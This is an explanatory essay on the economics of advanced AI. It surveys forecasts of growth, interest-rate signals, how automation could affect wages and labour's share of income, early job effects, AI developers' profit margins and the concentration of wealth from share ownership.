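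*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a common explanation for low forecasts. It says that economists mostly don't anticipate artificial general intelligence, while AI researchers do, and that low estimates are based only on the capabilities of recent models. This is a fair criticism of the task-based estimates, but it doesn't explain the survey, in which economists had to assume very capable AI and still expected growth of only 3.5 percent.

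The respondents' reasons included slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and the lack of any precedent for lasting double-digit growth in a rich country. Some also expected many people to stop working, which would lower GDP. A few of these reasons are weaker in the rapid scenario. An ageing population, for example, reduces the number of workers, but that matters much less if machines can do the work. Respondents may have started from the familiar 2 percent growth rate and adjusted it too little.

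The institute invited almost 5,000 experts to complete the survey, but only 147 did. The economists who completed it were younger and more likely to be European than those invited, though correcting for this hardly changed the results. The survey closed in February 2026, before most of the year's progress in AI.

That progress has led some people to expect superintelligence sooner. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, Patel wrote that earlier in the year superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's main argument is that automated AI research would compress many years of progress into one.

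In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself that dramatically on a fixed stock of chips within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a software loop is too thin. That is a reasonable reading of the estimates of diminishing returns covered earlier. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

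Erdil is sceptical of early dates for full automation, but he thinks it could produce explosive growth. According to Karger and colleagues, he and Tamay Besiroglu argued in 2024 that if AI could broadly replace human labour, there would be about a 50 percent chance of explosive growth by 2100. His disagreement with Patel is therefore mostly about whether full automation arrives around 2030 or around 2040. He disagrees more with the median economist, who doesn't expect explosive growth even if such AI arrives.

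### Interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024) that if investors expect very fast growth, real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) should rise. Someone who expects to be three times as rich in ten years has little reason to save now and a good reason to borrow. If many people think this way, lenders can charge higher rates.

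The standard formula is

real interest rate = ρ + θ × growth of consumption per person

Here ρ measures impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. If θ is 2, those rates become 5 and 21 percent.

Real interest rates should rise if people expect AI either to make them rich or to kill them soon, because in both cases they have less reason to save. We therefore can't tell from high real rates which outcome investors expect, but low rates are evidence that they expect neither.

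US bond yields, the interest rates investors earn on bonds, gave little support in 2023 and 2024 to the view that AI will produce very fast growth. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied yields around major AI model releases in those years. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, including on bonds that protect investors from inflation. In standard theory, this means investors lowered their expectations of growth or saw extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely.

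Yields may have fallen for other reasons. They respond to surprises, so they could fall after an impressive release if investors had expected an even better one. The study covers few releases, and other economic news came out in the same weeks. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may also save more, which would push yields down even if they expect the economy to grow fast.

More recently, the yield on ten-year US government bonds has risen, by about 1 percentage point in the year to October 2026, according to Baker. The usual explanation is AI spending, but Baker is unsure and suggests that investors may expect the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to keep its rates higher. Inflation could also explain the rise, since yields on ordinary bonds go up when investors expect inflation to last. Brown reports that consumer prices in October were 3.8 percent higher than a year earlier.

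AI companies' borrowing can also raise interest rates, even if nobody expects fast growth. If expected growth did explain the whole increase, the formula implies that investors raised their forecast for growth over the next ten years by half a point to one point a year. That is far from 10 percent growth, but it is consistent with a small chance of it. For example, if investors saw a 10 percent chance that growth would be 8 points higher in the second half of the decade, expected average growth over the ten years would rise by only 0.4 points.

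### What would distinguish fast from slow growth

The most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios, with growth of about 10 percent a year until 2030, is the easiest to check because it has a deadline. If growth is only 3 percent in the first year, it must average about 12.5 percent over the remaining three to catch up. After two years at 3 percent, it must average almost 18 percent over the last two. The scenario will become very hard to believe by the end of 2028 unless growth has risen sharply.

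Amodei's broader forecast has no such deadline, so productivity over several years is a better test. The computer boom of the late 1990s raised annual TFP growth by about 0.65 percentage points, according to Karger and colleagues. A similar boost from AI would bring labour productivity growth to around 3 percent, which is easily consistent with the slow view. Productivity growth above 5 percent for two or three years would be much harder to reconcile with that view, unless it came merely from firms dismissing their least productive workers.

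The source of the growth also matters. If AI use is driving it, productivity should rise in industries that buy AI, such as law, insurance and accounting, and keep rising after datacentre spending levels off. If the weak-link models are right, work that AI can't do should become more expensive relative to work it can do. For example, the price of having a contract drafted might fall to a tenth of what it was while the price of a new roof rises.

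Robots would give an earlier sign of whether growth can last beyond office work. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. The next thing to check would be whether such robots cost less than the workers they replace. In financial markets, a rise in the yields of inflation-protected bonds would be more informative than a rise in ordinary bond yields, especially if it continued after AI companies began borrowing much less.

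Slow growth would be evidence against Amodei's view only if powerful AI had already arrived. If it arrives around 2030, as Patel expects, and the economy is still growing by 3 percent a few years later, the economists in the survey will have been right about how the economy responds to AI. If it arrives around 2040, as Erdil expects, growth of 3 percent in the early 2030s won't show whether they were right.

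## What would happen to wages and to workers' share of income?

Workers can lose most of their share of national income without losing any pay. In the economy where machines can replace people completely, Y = AK + BL, workers might at first produce 60 units of output and machines 40. If the machines multiply until they produce 940, total output rises from 100 to 1,000. Workers still produce 60 and, in a competitive market, still earn 60, but their share of income falls from 60 percent to 6 percent.

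The average wage equals the labour share times output per worker, so the faster the economy grows, the further the share can fall before wages do. After ten years of 10 percent annual growth with the same number of workers, output is 2.6 times as large. If the labour share started at about 60 percent, it would have to drop below 23 percent for the average wage to be lower than at the start. With 20 percent annual growth, that threshold is just under 10 percent.

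### More machines and better machines

If capital and labour are the only inputs, and doubling both doubles output, adding more of the same machines can't lower the average wage. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as natives, wages return to their old level once firms have built enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, natives as a group gain by specialising, although natives with the most similar skills to the immigrants may lose.

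If machines are even slightly imperfect substitutes for people, the average wage rises as the number of machines grows. If they are perfect substitutes, wages rise only as fast as people get better at their work.

Better machines can lower wages. Suppose investors can buy robots that make shirts on their own or sewing machines for tailors to use. When the robots improve, investors move money out of sewing machines until both investments earn the same return. Each tailor then has less equipment and makes fewer shirts, so wages fall. In Trammell and Korinek's model, if equipment earns 40 percent of income in the sector that employs people, doubling the robots' productivity cuts equipment per worker by 69 percent and wages by 37 percent. Extra saving doesn't raise wages, because the new money also goes into robots.

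Wages in this model can still rise if workers become more productive fast enough. If robots improve by 2 percent a year, workers have to improve by more than 1.3 percent a year.

Scarce land can also lower wages, because robots and people compete for it. But by Trammell and Korinek's formula, wages still rise as machines improve and multiply if σ, which measures how easily machines can replace workers, is below 1 divided by land's share of income. If land earns 5 percent of income, the limit for σ is 20, so land lowers wages only if robots are nearly perfect substitutes for workers.

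### A race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. As technology advances, machines can do more of these tasks. Workers benefit at first because they can concentrate on the remaining tasks, which the economy still needs. But if machines take over tasks faster than investors build machines, there are eventually too many workers for the tasks that are left.

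The next table applies their formula to a made-up economy with 100 workers, where a machine does as much as one worker at any task it can do, and σ between tasks is 0.5.

| Tasks machines can do | Number of machines | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 100 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 300 | 300 | 2.3 | 75% |
| 75% | 300 | 400 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 90% | 300 | 400 | 1.0 | 25% |
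| 90% | 3,000 | 2,700 | 7.3 | 27% |
| 100% | 3,000 | 3,100 | 1.0 | 3% |

Wages collapse when machines can do 75 percent of tasks. Human work is then no scarcer than machine work, so a worker earns what a machine earns. If people are still needed for 10 percent of tasks, building ten times as many machines makes human work scarce again and raises wages. If machines can do every task, building more of them doesn't raise wages.

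If some tasks always remain for people, long-run wage growth depends on how fast machines take over the remaining ones. With the parameters of Korinek and Suh's simulations, their formulas give these results:

| Remaining human tasks automated per year | Wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Rapid automation can therefore be very good for workers, up to a limit that depends on how fast the economy can build machines. The figures above assume that a dollar of capital produces 50 cents a year after full automation, in which case wages collapse once automation exceeds 18 percent a year. If a dollar produced only 24 cents, the starting value in GATE, the threshold would be 5 percent. Growth of 10 percent a year requires automation of about 5 to 7 percent a year if σ is between 0.3 and 0.5,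 so expensive machines would be bad for wages as well as for growth.

Korinek and Suh also simulate four scenarios:

- **Business as usual:** Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages roughly keep pace.
- **Full automation in 20 years:** Wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything. Output eventually grows by 18 percent a year.
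- **Full automation in 5 years:** Wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation:** Machines quickly take over many tasks but struggle with the rest. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

With their parameters, wages collapse to a little over a third of the starting level. The size of the fall is much less certain than its direction. Trammell and Korinek point out that two models can fit all the past data equally well and still imply very different wages after full automation.

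Fixed resources make the outlook for wages worse. In Korinek and Suh's model, if minerals or land earn 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. But this version of the model assumes that automation is the only form of technological progress. When they let AI speed up research in general, wages are higher.

### Pay tied to the price of computation

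Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, looks further ahead in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), to a world where AI can do every kind of work if given enough compute. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Bottleneck work includes producing food and energy, while supplementary work perhaps includes crafts, hospitality and literature.

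As compute becomes abundant, AI takes on every kind of bottleneck work, because the number of people is limited and growth would stall if any bottleneck depended on them alone. People can still do some of this work. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because it isn't worth using compute on.

An employer will then pay a person no more than it would cost to replace them with AI. If AI needs compute that could otherwise produce $80 of output to do an hour of a radiologist's work, no hospital will pay a radiologist more than $80 an hour. Workers who do only supplementary work earn less than their replacement cost, because otherwise AI would take over that work too.

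A better algorithm for reading scans lowers this ceiling on radiologists' wages. But if algorithms improved equally at everything, replacing a radiologist would take less compute and each chip would be worth more because it could produce more, so the ceiling would not change. The workers most at risk are therefore those whose work AI gets more efficient at faster than it does at other work.

In the long run, output grows with the stock of compute while wages stay near their ceiling, so workers' share of income approaches zero. Restrepo's result doesn't include a date, but his figures allow a rough estimate. He puts the economy's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18, so eight billion brains would have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all today's computers. Computers would match that capacity in 10 to 15 years if theirs tripled every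 year, or in 60 to 90 years if it grew 20 percent a year.

People need not become poorer even if labour's share of income falls close to zero. Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If wages did fall below that level, workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they did before and earn their old wages. But such a zone would also need land and equipment, whose owners could earn more by renting them to the AI economy. This is how wages fall in Trammell and Korinek's example. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

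The proof also covers only the total, so some workers could lose a great deal. If compute is the main constraint, AI takes over work gradually and people have time to move to other jobs. But if algorithms are the main constraint, a breakthrough can automate a job suddenly. Workers whose last remaining task is automated this way take an immediate pay cut, while others with skills that AI still lacks may earn large premiums for a while.

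### Physical work and the link with growth

Bara (2025) argues in a short reply, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, that physical work could keep the labour share well above zero because robots need vastly more computation than chatbots. In his example, half of income goes to cognitive work and half to physical work. AI takes over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92, and workers receive roughly half of all income in the 80 years between.

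The dates are only illustrative. Bara assumes that compute grows by about 22 percent a year, but if it tripled every year, machines would take over physical work after 17 years. Workers' share of income stays positive forever only if some essential task can't be automated or compute stops growing.

Jones and Tonetti show how closely pay and growth are connected. Their model has three possible long-run outcomes:

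| Work that people still do | Capital share | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| None after some date | 100% | Explosive |
| A shrinking share that never reaches zero | About 37% | Accelerates for a long time |
| At least 3% of tasks, forever | 0% | Falls to about 0.5% a year |

The weak links that slow growth, the tasks that still need people, also protect wages. When machines are almost unlimited, adding another is worth very little, while the few tasks that need people become very valuable. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, workers eventually receive nearly all of the income. If no tasks need people, growth explodes and the owners of capital receive all of it. This is the extreme version of the "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality" economy that Amodei warns about.

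But fast growth doesn't always require a low labour share. In the middle row, workers still keep more than 60 percent of income when growth nears 19 percent a year, long after 2100. Korinek and Suh's model also allows wages to grow by 10 percent a year or more. In both cases, machines keep taking over human work quickly but never take over all of it. The remaining work protects workers' income, and growth depends on how fast that work shrinks.

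If AI continues past patterns, the three growth paths barely differ for the first 75 years, so we won't be able to tell from growth figures where the labour share is heading.

### Which workers would lose?

An AI genius may be a bigger threat to ordinary office workers than to human geniuses. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) divides knowledge workers into routine workers, who can only apply existing knowledge and may get answers wrong, and geniuses, who create new knowledge. Creating new knowledge gets harder the further a question is from what is already known.

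A doctor with an unusual patient, for example, might guess from the most similar cases in textbooks. Research on that patient's exact condition would give a better answer but is normally far too expensive. If AI makes such research cheap, hospitals have less need for the doctor's guess.

In Agrawal and colleagues' model, human geniuses first move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. In the long run, AI may completely displace routine workers if it becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses. The model covers only knowledge work, so it leaves out the possibility that workers move into other kinds of jobs, such as electrical work.

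Korinek and Suh reach a similar conclusion when they model workers who differ in skill. A shrinking group of superstars earns more and more, while most workers lose much of their earning power.

Experimental evidence so far is mixed on whether AI narrows the productivity gap between workers. According to Trammell and Korinek, AI has narrowed the gap in programming, customer service, writing and legal analysis, but widened it in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries. In most of these studies, though, people worked with an AI assistant. An assistant may raise a weak programmer's pay by making them almost as good as a strong one, but an AI that can do the whole job won't raise their pay.

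Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* estimates AI's effects on two groups of American workers. The cognitive group consists of managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, and the other group is everyone else, including builders and electricians. The wage figures in the table are relative to an economy without AI.

| In 2030 | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
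|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, output is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, but workers' total income is only 0.5 percent higher. Nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. Electricians do very well because AI makes the economy richer but doesn't do their work. Meanwhile, 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

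In the paper's extreme scenario, the effect on the average wage ranges from −9 percent to +30 percent, depending on how easily the economy can add capital. Whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs depends on how freely employers can cut pay. If they can cut it freely, the cognitive wage is 42 percent lower, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If pay hardly adjusts, the wage is 3 percent higher, but 24 percent are unemployed.

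The model is probably too optimistic about people who change jobs. In the model, an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns the full wage for the new job, but the studies the paper cites find that displaced workers typically lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay, and those who switch occupations lose the most. The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which could remove the electricians' advantage.

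### New jobs and human jobs

Technology has always created work as well as destroyed it. According to *Economic Scenarios*, new tasks for people roughly kept pace with automated ones in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but replaced only about half of them over the next 30 years.

New jobs would help workers much less if AI could do them from the start. Korinek and Suh point out that writing prompts for AI looked like a new job but consists of old skills such as deciding what one wants, writing it down and judging the result. Trammell and Korinek make the more general point that once machines have every human ability, they can do any new job a person could do.

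People may also keep jobs that customers want a person to do. Trammell and Korinek cite a list of such work by Korinek that includes childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and deciding which values AI should follow. Korinek and Suh add judges, and find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even if machines could do everything.

Workers could earn high pay even if people spent only a small share of their income on services provided by humans. If output rose twentyfold and people spent just 5 percent of their income on these services, the workers providing them would together earn an amount equal to all of today's output. Workers now receive 60 percent of that output. At 10 percent annual growth, output would rise twentyfold in about 31 years.

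Restrepo doubts that people would insist on human workers for long. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. He also asks whether parents would refuse a sick child better medical care because it lacked the human touch. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where people mostly want to get well, but weaker for sports. Chess engines have been far better than people for decades, and fans still watch human players.

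The price of compute still limits wages for services where customers would accept a good enough machine, but not for those where they want a human at any price. Nobody knows how much people in a much richer economy would spend on services they want only from humans.

Trammell and Korinek note that people still spend on horses and sailboats, long after engines replaced them for most uses. But steady spending on horses doesn't mean there is work for as many horses as before. A few thousand famous athletes and musicians could likewise receive much of the spending on human services, leaving little for everyone else.

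### What has happened to jobs so far

*Economic Scenarios* reports that AI has had fairly small effects on the American labour market as a whole. The paper estimates that by mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 percent of tasks and people were using it for about a tenth of the work on those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all work. Even a large effect on that work would be hard to see in national figures, so the data are consistent with both a modest change and the early stage of an extreme one.

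AI would probably reduce hiring before it caused any large layoffs. *Economic Scenarios* estimates that about 0.6 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs in a normal month. A company that stopped replacing them could shrink its office staff by about 7 percent a year without dismissing anyone. Young people looking for their first job would suffer most.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of American workers. They found that among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew.

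The comparison accounts for events that affected all of a company's staff equally, such as a fall in sales. It can't rule out a cause that affected only junior staff in exposed jobs. Many of these jobs are in software, where companies may have cut back on junior staff for other reasons.

Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found that chatbots had average effects close to zero on pay and hours in Denmark. The study surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations about their chatbot use and linked the answers to official records. This doesn't contradict the American study, since an average across all workers can hide losses among the youngest, and a survey of workers leaves out people who never got a job. Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026, which can do far more work alone.

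Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by whether the user works with the model or hands over the task. *Economic Scenarios* reports that people hand over the task in about half of conversations in the Claude app, compared with about three quarters when companies connect their own software to the model. If companies shift from chatting with AI to building it into their software, automation could therefore rise even without better models.

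The index covers only one company's products, and it measures tasks rather than jobs. Someone who uses Claude to write a report may lose hours of paid work, spend the saved time on something more valuable, or get a report that nobody would have paid a person to write.

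## Who would receive the income that does not go to workers?

Suppose a law firm used to spend $1,000 on staff time to draft a contract and now pays an AI developer $100 to draft it. The firm keeps the other $900 at first. Once its rivals use the same AI, they undercut one another until most of the $900 has gone to clients through lower fees. If the clients are companies with competitors, they pass part of the saving on to their own customers. Only firms that face little competition, or that use AI better than their rivals, keep the saving for long.

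The developer also passes on most of its $100, and Anthropic's accounts show roughly where it goes. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September 2026. According to the research company Sacra, this was 1.72 times what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure, which therefore took about $58 of every $100 in revenue. Everything else cost $45, including $12 in charges for matching employees' donations to charity, leaving an operating loss of $3.

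The $58 goes to the owners of datacentres, who pay chip makers, builders and power companies. Which of them gets rich depends on what is scarce. Economists use "rent" for income beyond what it takes to keep a resource in use. If a chip costs $1 an hour to own and run, and a developer pays $3 an hour for it, its owner earns $2 an hour in rent.

Chip owners seem to be earning a lot of rent now. In a June 2026 conversation with two economists, Patel noted that the H100, an Nvidia AI chip, costs more to hire than it did three years ago, although better chips have come out and there are far more of them. The same chip can do more valuable work when it runs a smarter model, so developers bid more for it. More chip factories would eventually bring the price down.

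The supply of land is fixed, but it does not yet limit growth. Trammell and Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A site with a large power connection is worth much more than pasture, so some landowners and power companies will do well. But all natural resources together earn only about 5 percent of world income.

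### How much could AI developers keep?

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that AI will probably have three or four big developers, just as cloud computing has a few big providers. A newcomer would need about $100 billion and rare skills, and its arrival would reduce the profits that attracted it. Amodei expects profit margins in such an industry to be moderate.

He based this on a textbook model named after the French economist Cournot. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given. Selling more pushes down the price for everyone, but a firm with many rivals bears only a small part of that loss, so it sells more. If all the firms have the same costs, the result is

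(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ (n × ε)

Here n is the number of firms, and marginal cost is the cost of running the model for one more request. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent.

| Number of firms | Margin if ε = 1 | Margin if ε = 2 | Margin if ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 3 | 33% | 17% | 8% |
| 4 | 25% | 13% | 6% |
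| 10 | 10% | 5% | 3% |

With three firms and a demand elasticity of 2, a request that costs $1.00 to run sells for $1.20. The extra 20 cents also has to pay for research and for training the next model.

Margins now look higher than that. PitchBook (2026), an investment-data firm, estimates that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was about 44 percent in the second quarter. For three firms to have this margin in Cournot's model, ε would have to be about 0.76, so a 10 percent price cut would raise sales by less than 8 percent. A more likely explanation is that the firms sell different products, while the formula assumes they all sell the same one. Amodei thinks AI models differ more than cloud services do, because Claude, GPT and Gemini are better at different kinds of work and even different kinds of coding.

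An AI company can have a high gross margin and still lose money. In Amodei's made-up example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion. The model makes a $2 billion profit, but the company loses money because it is already spending $10 billion to train the next one. Amodei expects the industry to become reliably profitable once training budgets stop growing so fast.

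Patel replied that a developer would keep its margins for about two months if it stopped training new models. Customers pay extra for a model only if it is better than the alternative, so the developer has to stay ahead forever. Patel also thinks staying ahead is unusually hard in AI because new algorithms spread faster than most technologies.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are the best test of this objection. Suppose an open-weight model does a job for $1 of computing, and a leading model does it better by an amount worth 30 cents to the customer. The leading developer can then charge at most $1.30. If the open-weight model is good enough that the customer gains nothing from a better one, the developer can charge at most $1.

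Developers' profits depend on how much work needs the very best model. Amodei admits that a smarter chatbot no longer helps the average consumer much. Telling someone to restart a Mac might be worth a few cents, he says, while telling a drug company how to rearrange a molecule might be worth tens of millions of dollars. He expects some developers to charge for results, which would let them take a larger part of such gains. But a drug company won't pay millions for advice it can get from a rival model for a few dollars.

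Some American companies already use Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to customise. Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor has built on Kimi, a model from the start-up Moonshot AI.

Competition from cheaper rivals has had a small effect on Anthropic so far. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. This is about 5 percent of second-quarter revenue, and total revenue still rose by 47 percent. Anthropic's operating margin, adjusted for share-based pay and the charity charges, fell from 19 to 15 percent, mostly because a chip shortage forced it to buy expensive compute at short notice.

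Anthropic is trying to avoid the shortage with long-term contracts. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within a year. These contracts will lower its costs if demand keeps growing. If open-weight models take its customers, Anthropic will still owe the money, and the datacentre owners will benefit more from the contracts than Anthropic will.

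Amodei accepts one argument against lasting profit margins. If AI models could build other AI models, anyone might be able to build anything, and no company would have an advantage that others couldn't copy. He thinks this would affect the whole economy at once, and only long after the "country of geniuses" arrives. AI would still need computing power, so if the knowledge of how to build it became free, developers would lose their profits, but chip owners could earn more until chips also became plentiful.

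### Would inventors keep 2 percent again?

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States since the Second World War had kept only about 2 percent of the value they created. Most of the rest went to their customers. Trammell and Patel give the example of railways, which did more for the people who bought and sold goods than for railway engineers and owners.

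Investors may be betting that AI developers will capture more than 2 percent of the gains. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, US output in 2030 is about $11 trillion a year higher than it would be without AI, and 2 percent of that is roughly $215 billion. In the modest scenario, the gain is only about $0.5 trillion, and 2 percent is $10 billion. PitchBook calculates that to justify its $965 billion valuation, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 with gross margins of 40 to 50 percent, which is a gross profit of about $140 billion to $225 billion for a single company.

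The comparison is rough because gross profit has to cover research and some of the revenue would come from abroad. But the valuation makes sense only if the gains from AI are enormous or developers keep far more than 2 percent of them.

AI developers might be able to keep much of the value. A developer can sell access to its AI over the internet without handing over the model, so rivals can't take it apart and copy it as they could a new machine. A developer could also keep its best model to itself, use it to invent drugs, and profit from the drugs as well as the AI. However, open-weight models are only about six to nine months behind the leaders, according to rough figures that Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, used in the June conversation with Patel. Such a short lead would normally make it hard to keep much of the value, but it could matter a great deal if AI were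 improving itself rapidly.

Imas asks whether AI will be more like electricity or like social media. Almost everyone uses both, but most of the benefits of electricity went to users instead of power companies, while social media platforms kept the economic rents. The recent spread of open-weight models makes electricity look like the better comparison for now.

Even if Nordhaus's figure applied to AI, the other 98 percent of the gains might not reach everyone. His estimate covers innovators' extra profits, not the ordinary return on machines, which is a much larger part of the economy and would grow if chips took over human work. Lower prices also help people in proportion to what they spend. A family that spends $100,000 a year gains five times as much from a 20 percent fall in prices as a family that spends $20,000, and someone with no income gains nothing.

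### Who owns the companies?

Profits belong to shareholders, and stock ownership in the United States is highly concentrated. The next table combines first-quarter 2026 figures from the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) and *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026) with totals that The Motley Fool took from the same data.

| Households, by wealth | Percentage of all household-owned shares and mutual funds |
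|---|---|
| Richest 0.1% | 24% |
| Rest of the richest 1% | 26% |
| Next 9% | 37% |
| Next 40% | 12% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

The average household in the richest 0.1 percent owns about 11,000 times as much in shares as the average household in the poorest half. In 2022, 58 percent of families owned at least some shares, including through retirement accounts, but only 21 percent owned any directly. Housing is more evenly spread and makes up about half of the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. But Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is one of the worst assets to own during a leap in automation, since nobody needs it to make chips or robots.

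Shares already made up a record 33 percent of American household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the dot-com boom, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

### Why automation could make wealth ever more unequal

Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to become more concentrated unless wars, taxes or spendthrift heirs reduce large fortunes. He reasoned that the rich save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think his argument doesn't describe the past correctly but will hold once the economy is fully automated.

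Trammell and Patel think rising wages kept inequality in check. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so when the rich accumulated more hammers, each hammer earned less and workers became more valuable. In the first section's formula, with σ (the ease of replacing workers with machines) at 0.5, a tenfold increase in capital cuts capital owners' total income to a third of what it was, while wages more than triple. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports the view that capital has not been a good substitute for labour in the United States.

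If machines can do all the work, this check disappears. The same tenfold increase in capital multiplies its owners' income by 6.6 when σ is 2, and by ten when machines replace workers perfectly. People who save more then grow increasingly richer than everyone else, and their saving no longer raises wages.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for company shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation the income coefficient could settle at about 0.95, even if everyone saved the same fraction and earned the same return. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

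Differences in saving would increase inequality further. Suppose two equally rich families both earn 10 percent a year on their wealth. One reinvests 90 percent of the return, so its wealth grows by 9 percent a year. The other reinvests half, so its wealth grows by 5 percent a year. After 50 years, the first family is 6.5 times as rich as the second.

Private markets make this worse, because some of the best investments are open only to people who are already rich. The University of Michigan, for example, turned $20 million of OpenAI shares into $2 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Even a small advantage in returns compounds, and an investor who earned 12 percent a year instead of 10 would be 2.5 times as rich after 50 years. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in 2025. Trammell and Patel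 attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of secret technology, which small investors have no good way to value.

New companies have also helped make inherited wealth less dominant, since founders such as Mark Zuckerberg became richer than most heirs. If AI systems started new companies instead, the profits would go to whoever owned the AI.

### Would returns fall?

Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital can take nearly all income only if its return stays high forever, however much capital people accumulate. According to Project Syndicate, Matthew Rognlie made a similar objection to Piketty's original book, arguing that concentration partly corrects itself because the rate of profit falls.

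Albrecht adds that fast progress makes machines obsolete. If an AI chip loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, the chip has to earn 33 percent a year to be worth buying. If returns drop below that, people stop accumulating capital, which might happen when capital receives 70 or 80 percent of income.

The point about obsolescence is weaker than it looks, because machines lose value when better or cheaper ones come out, and those new machines can earn a higher return. For example, a machine that costs $100 and earns $24 a year might earn too little to be worth buying. If the price of an equally good machine falls by 25 percent a year, it will cost $56 after two years. If it still earns $24 a year, the annual return will be 43 percent.

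But the income from owning machines may also fall. Trammell told Patel that one could take decades of cheaper computing as a sign that the value of computation halves every 18 months. Returns would stay high only if people kept finding valuable new uses for machines. Trammell expects they will, though he says it could go either way.

Albrecht may be right that workers' share of income will not reach zero, but inequality could still rise sharply. If all capital were as concentrated as stocks are now, the richest 1 percent would receive half of all capital income. That would be 20 percent of national income if capital's share were 40 percent, and 35 percent if it were 70 percent.

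### Would the rich spend it or lose it?

Imas doubts that many people want wealth for its own sake. Rich people have usually wanted admiration, and won it by funding libraries and making other gifts. If returns fell, they would also have less reason to keep investing.

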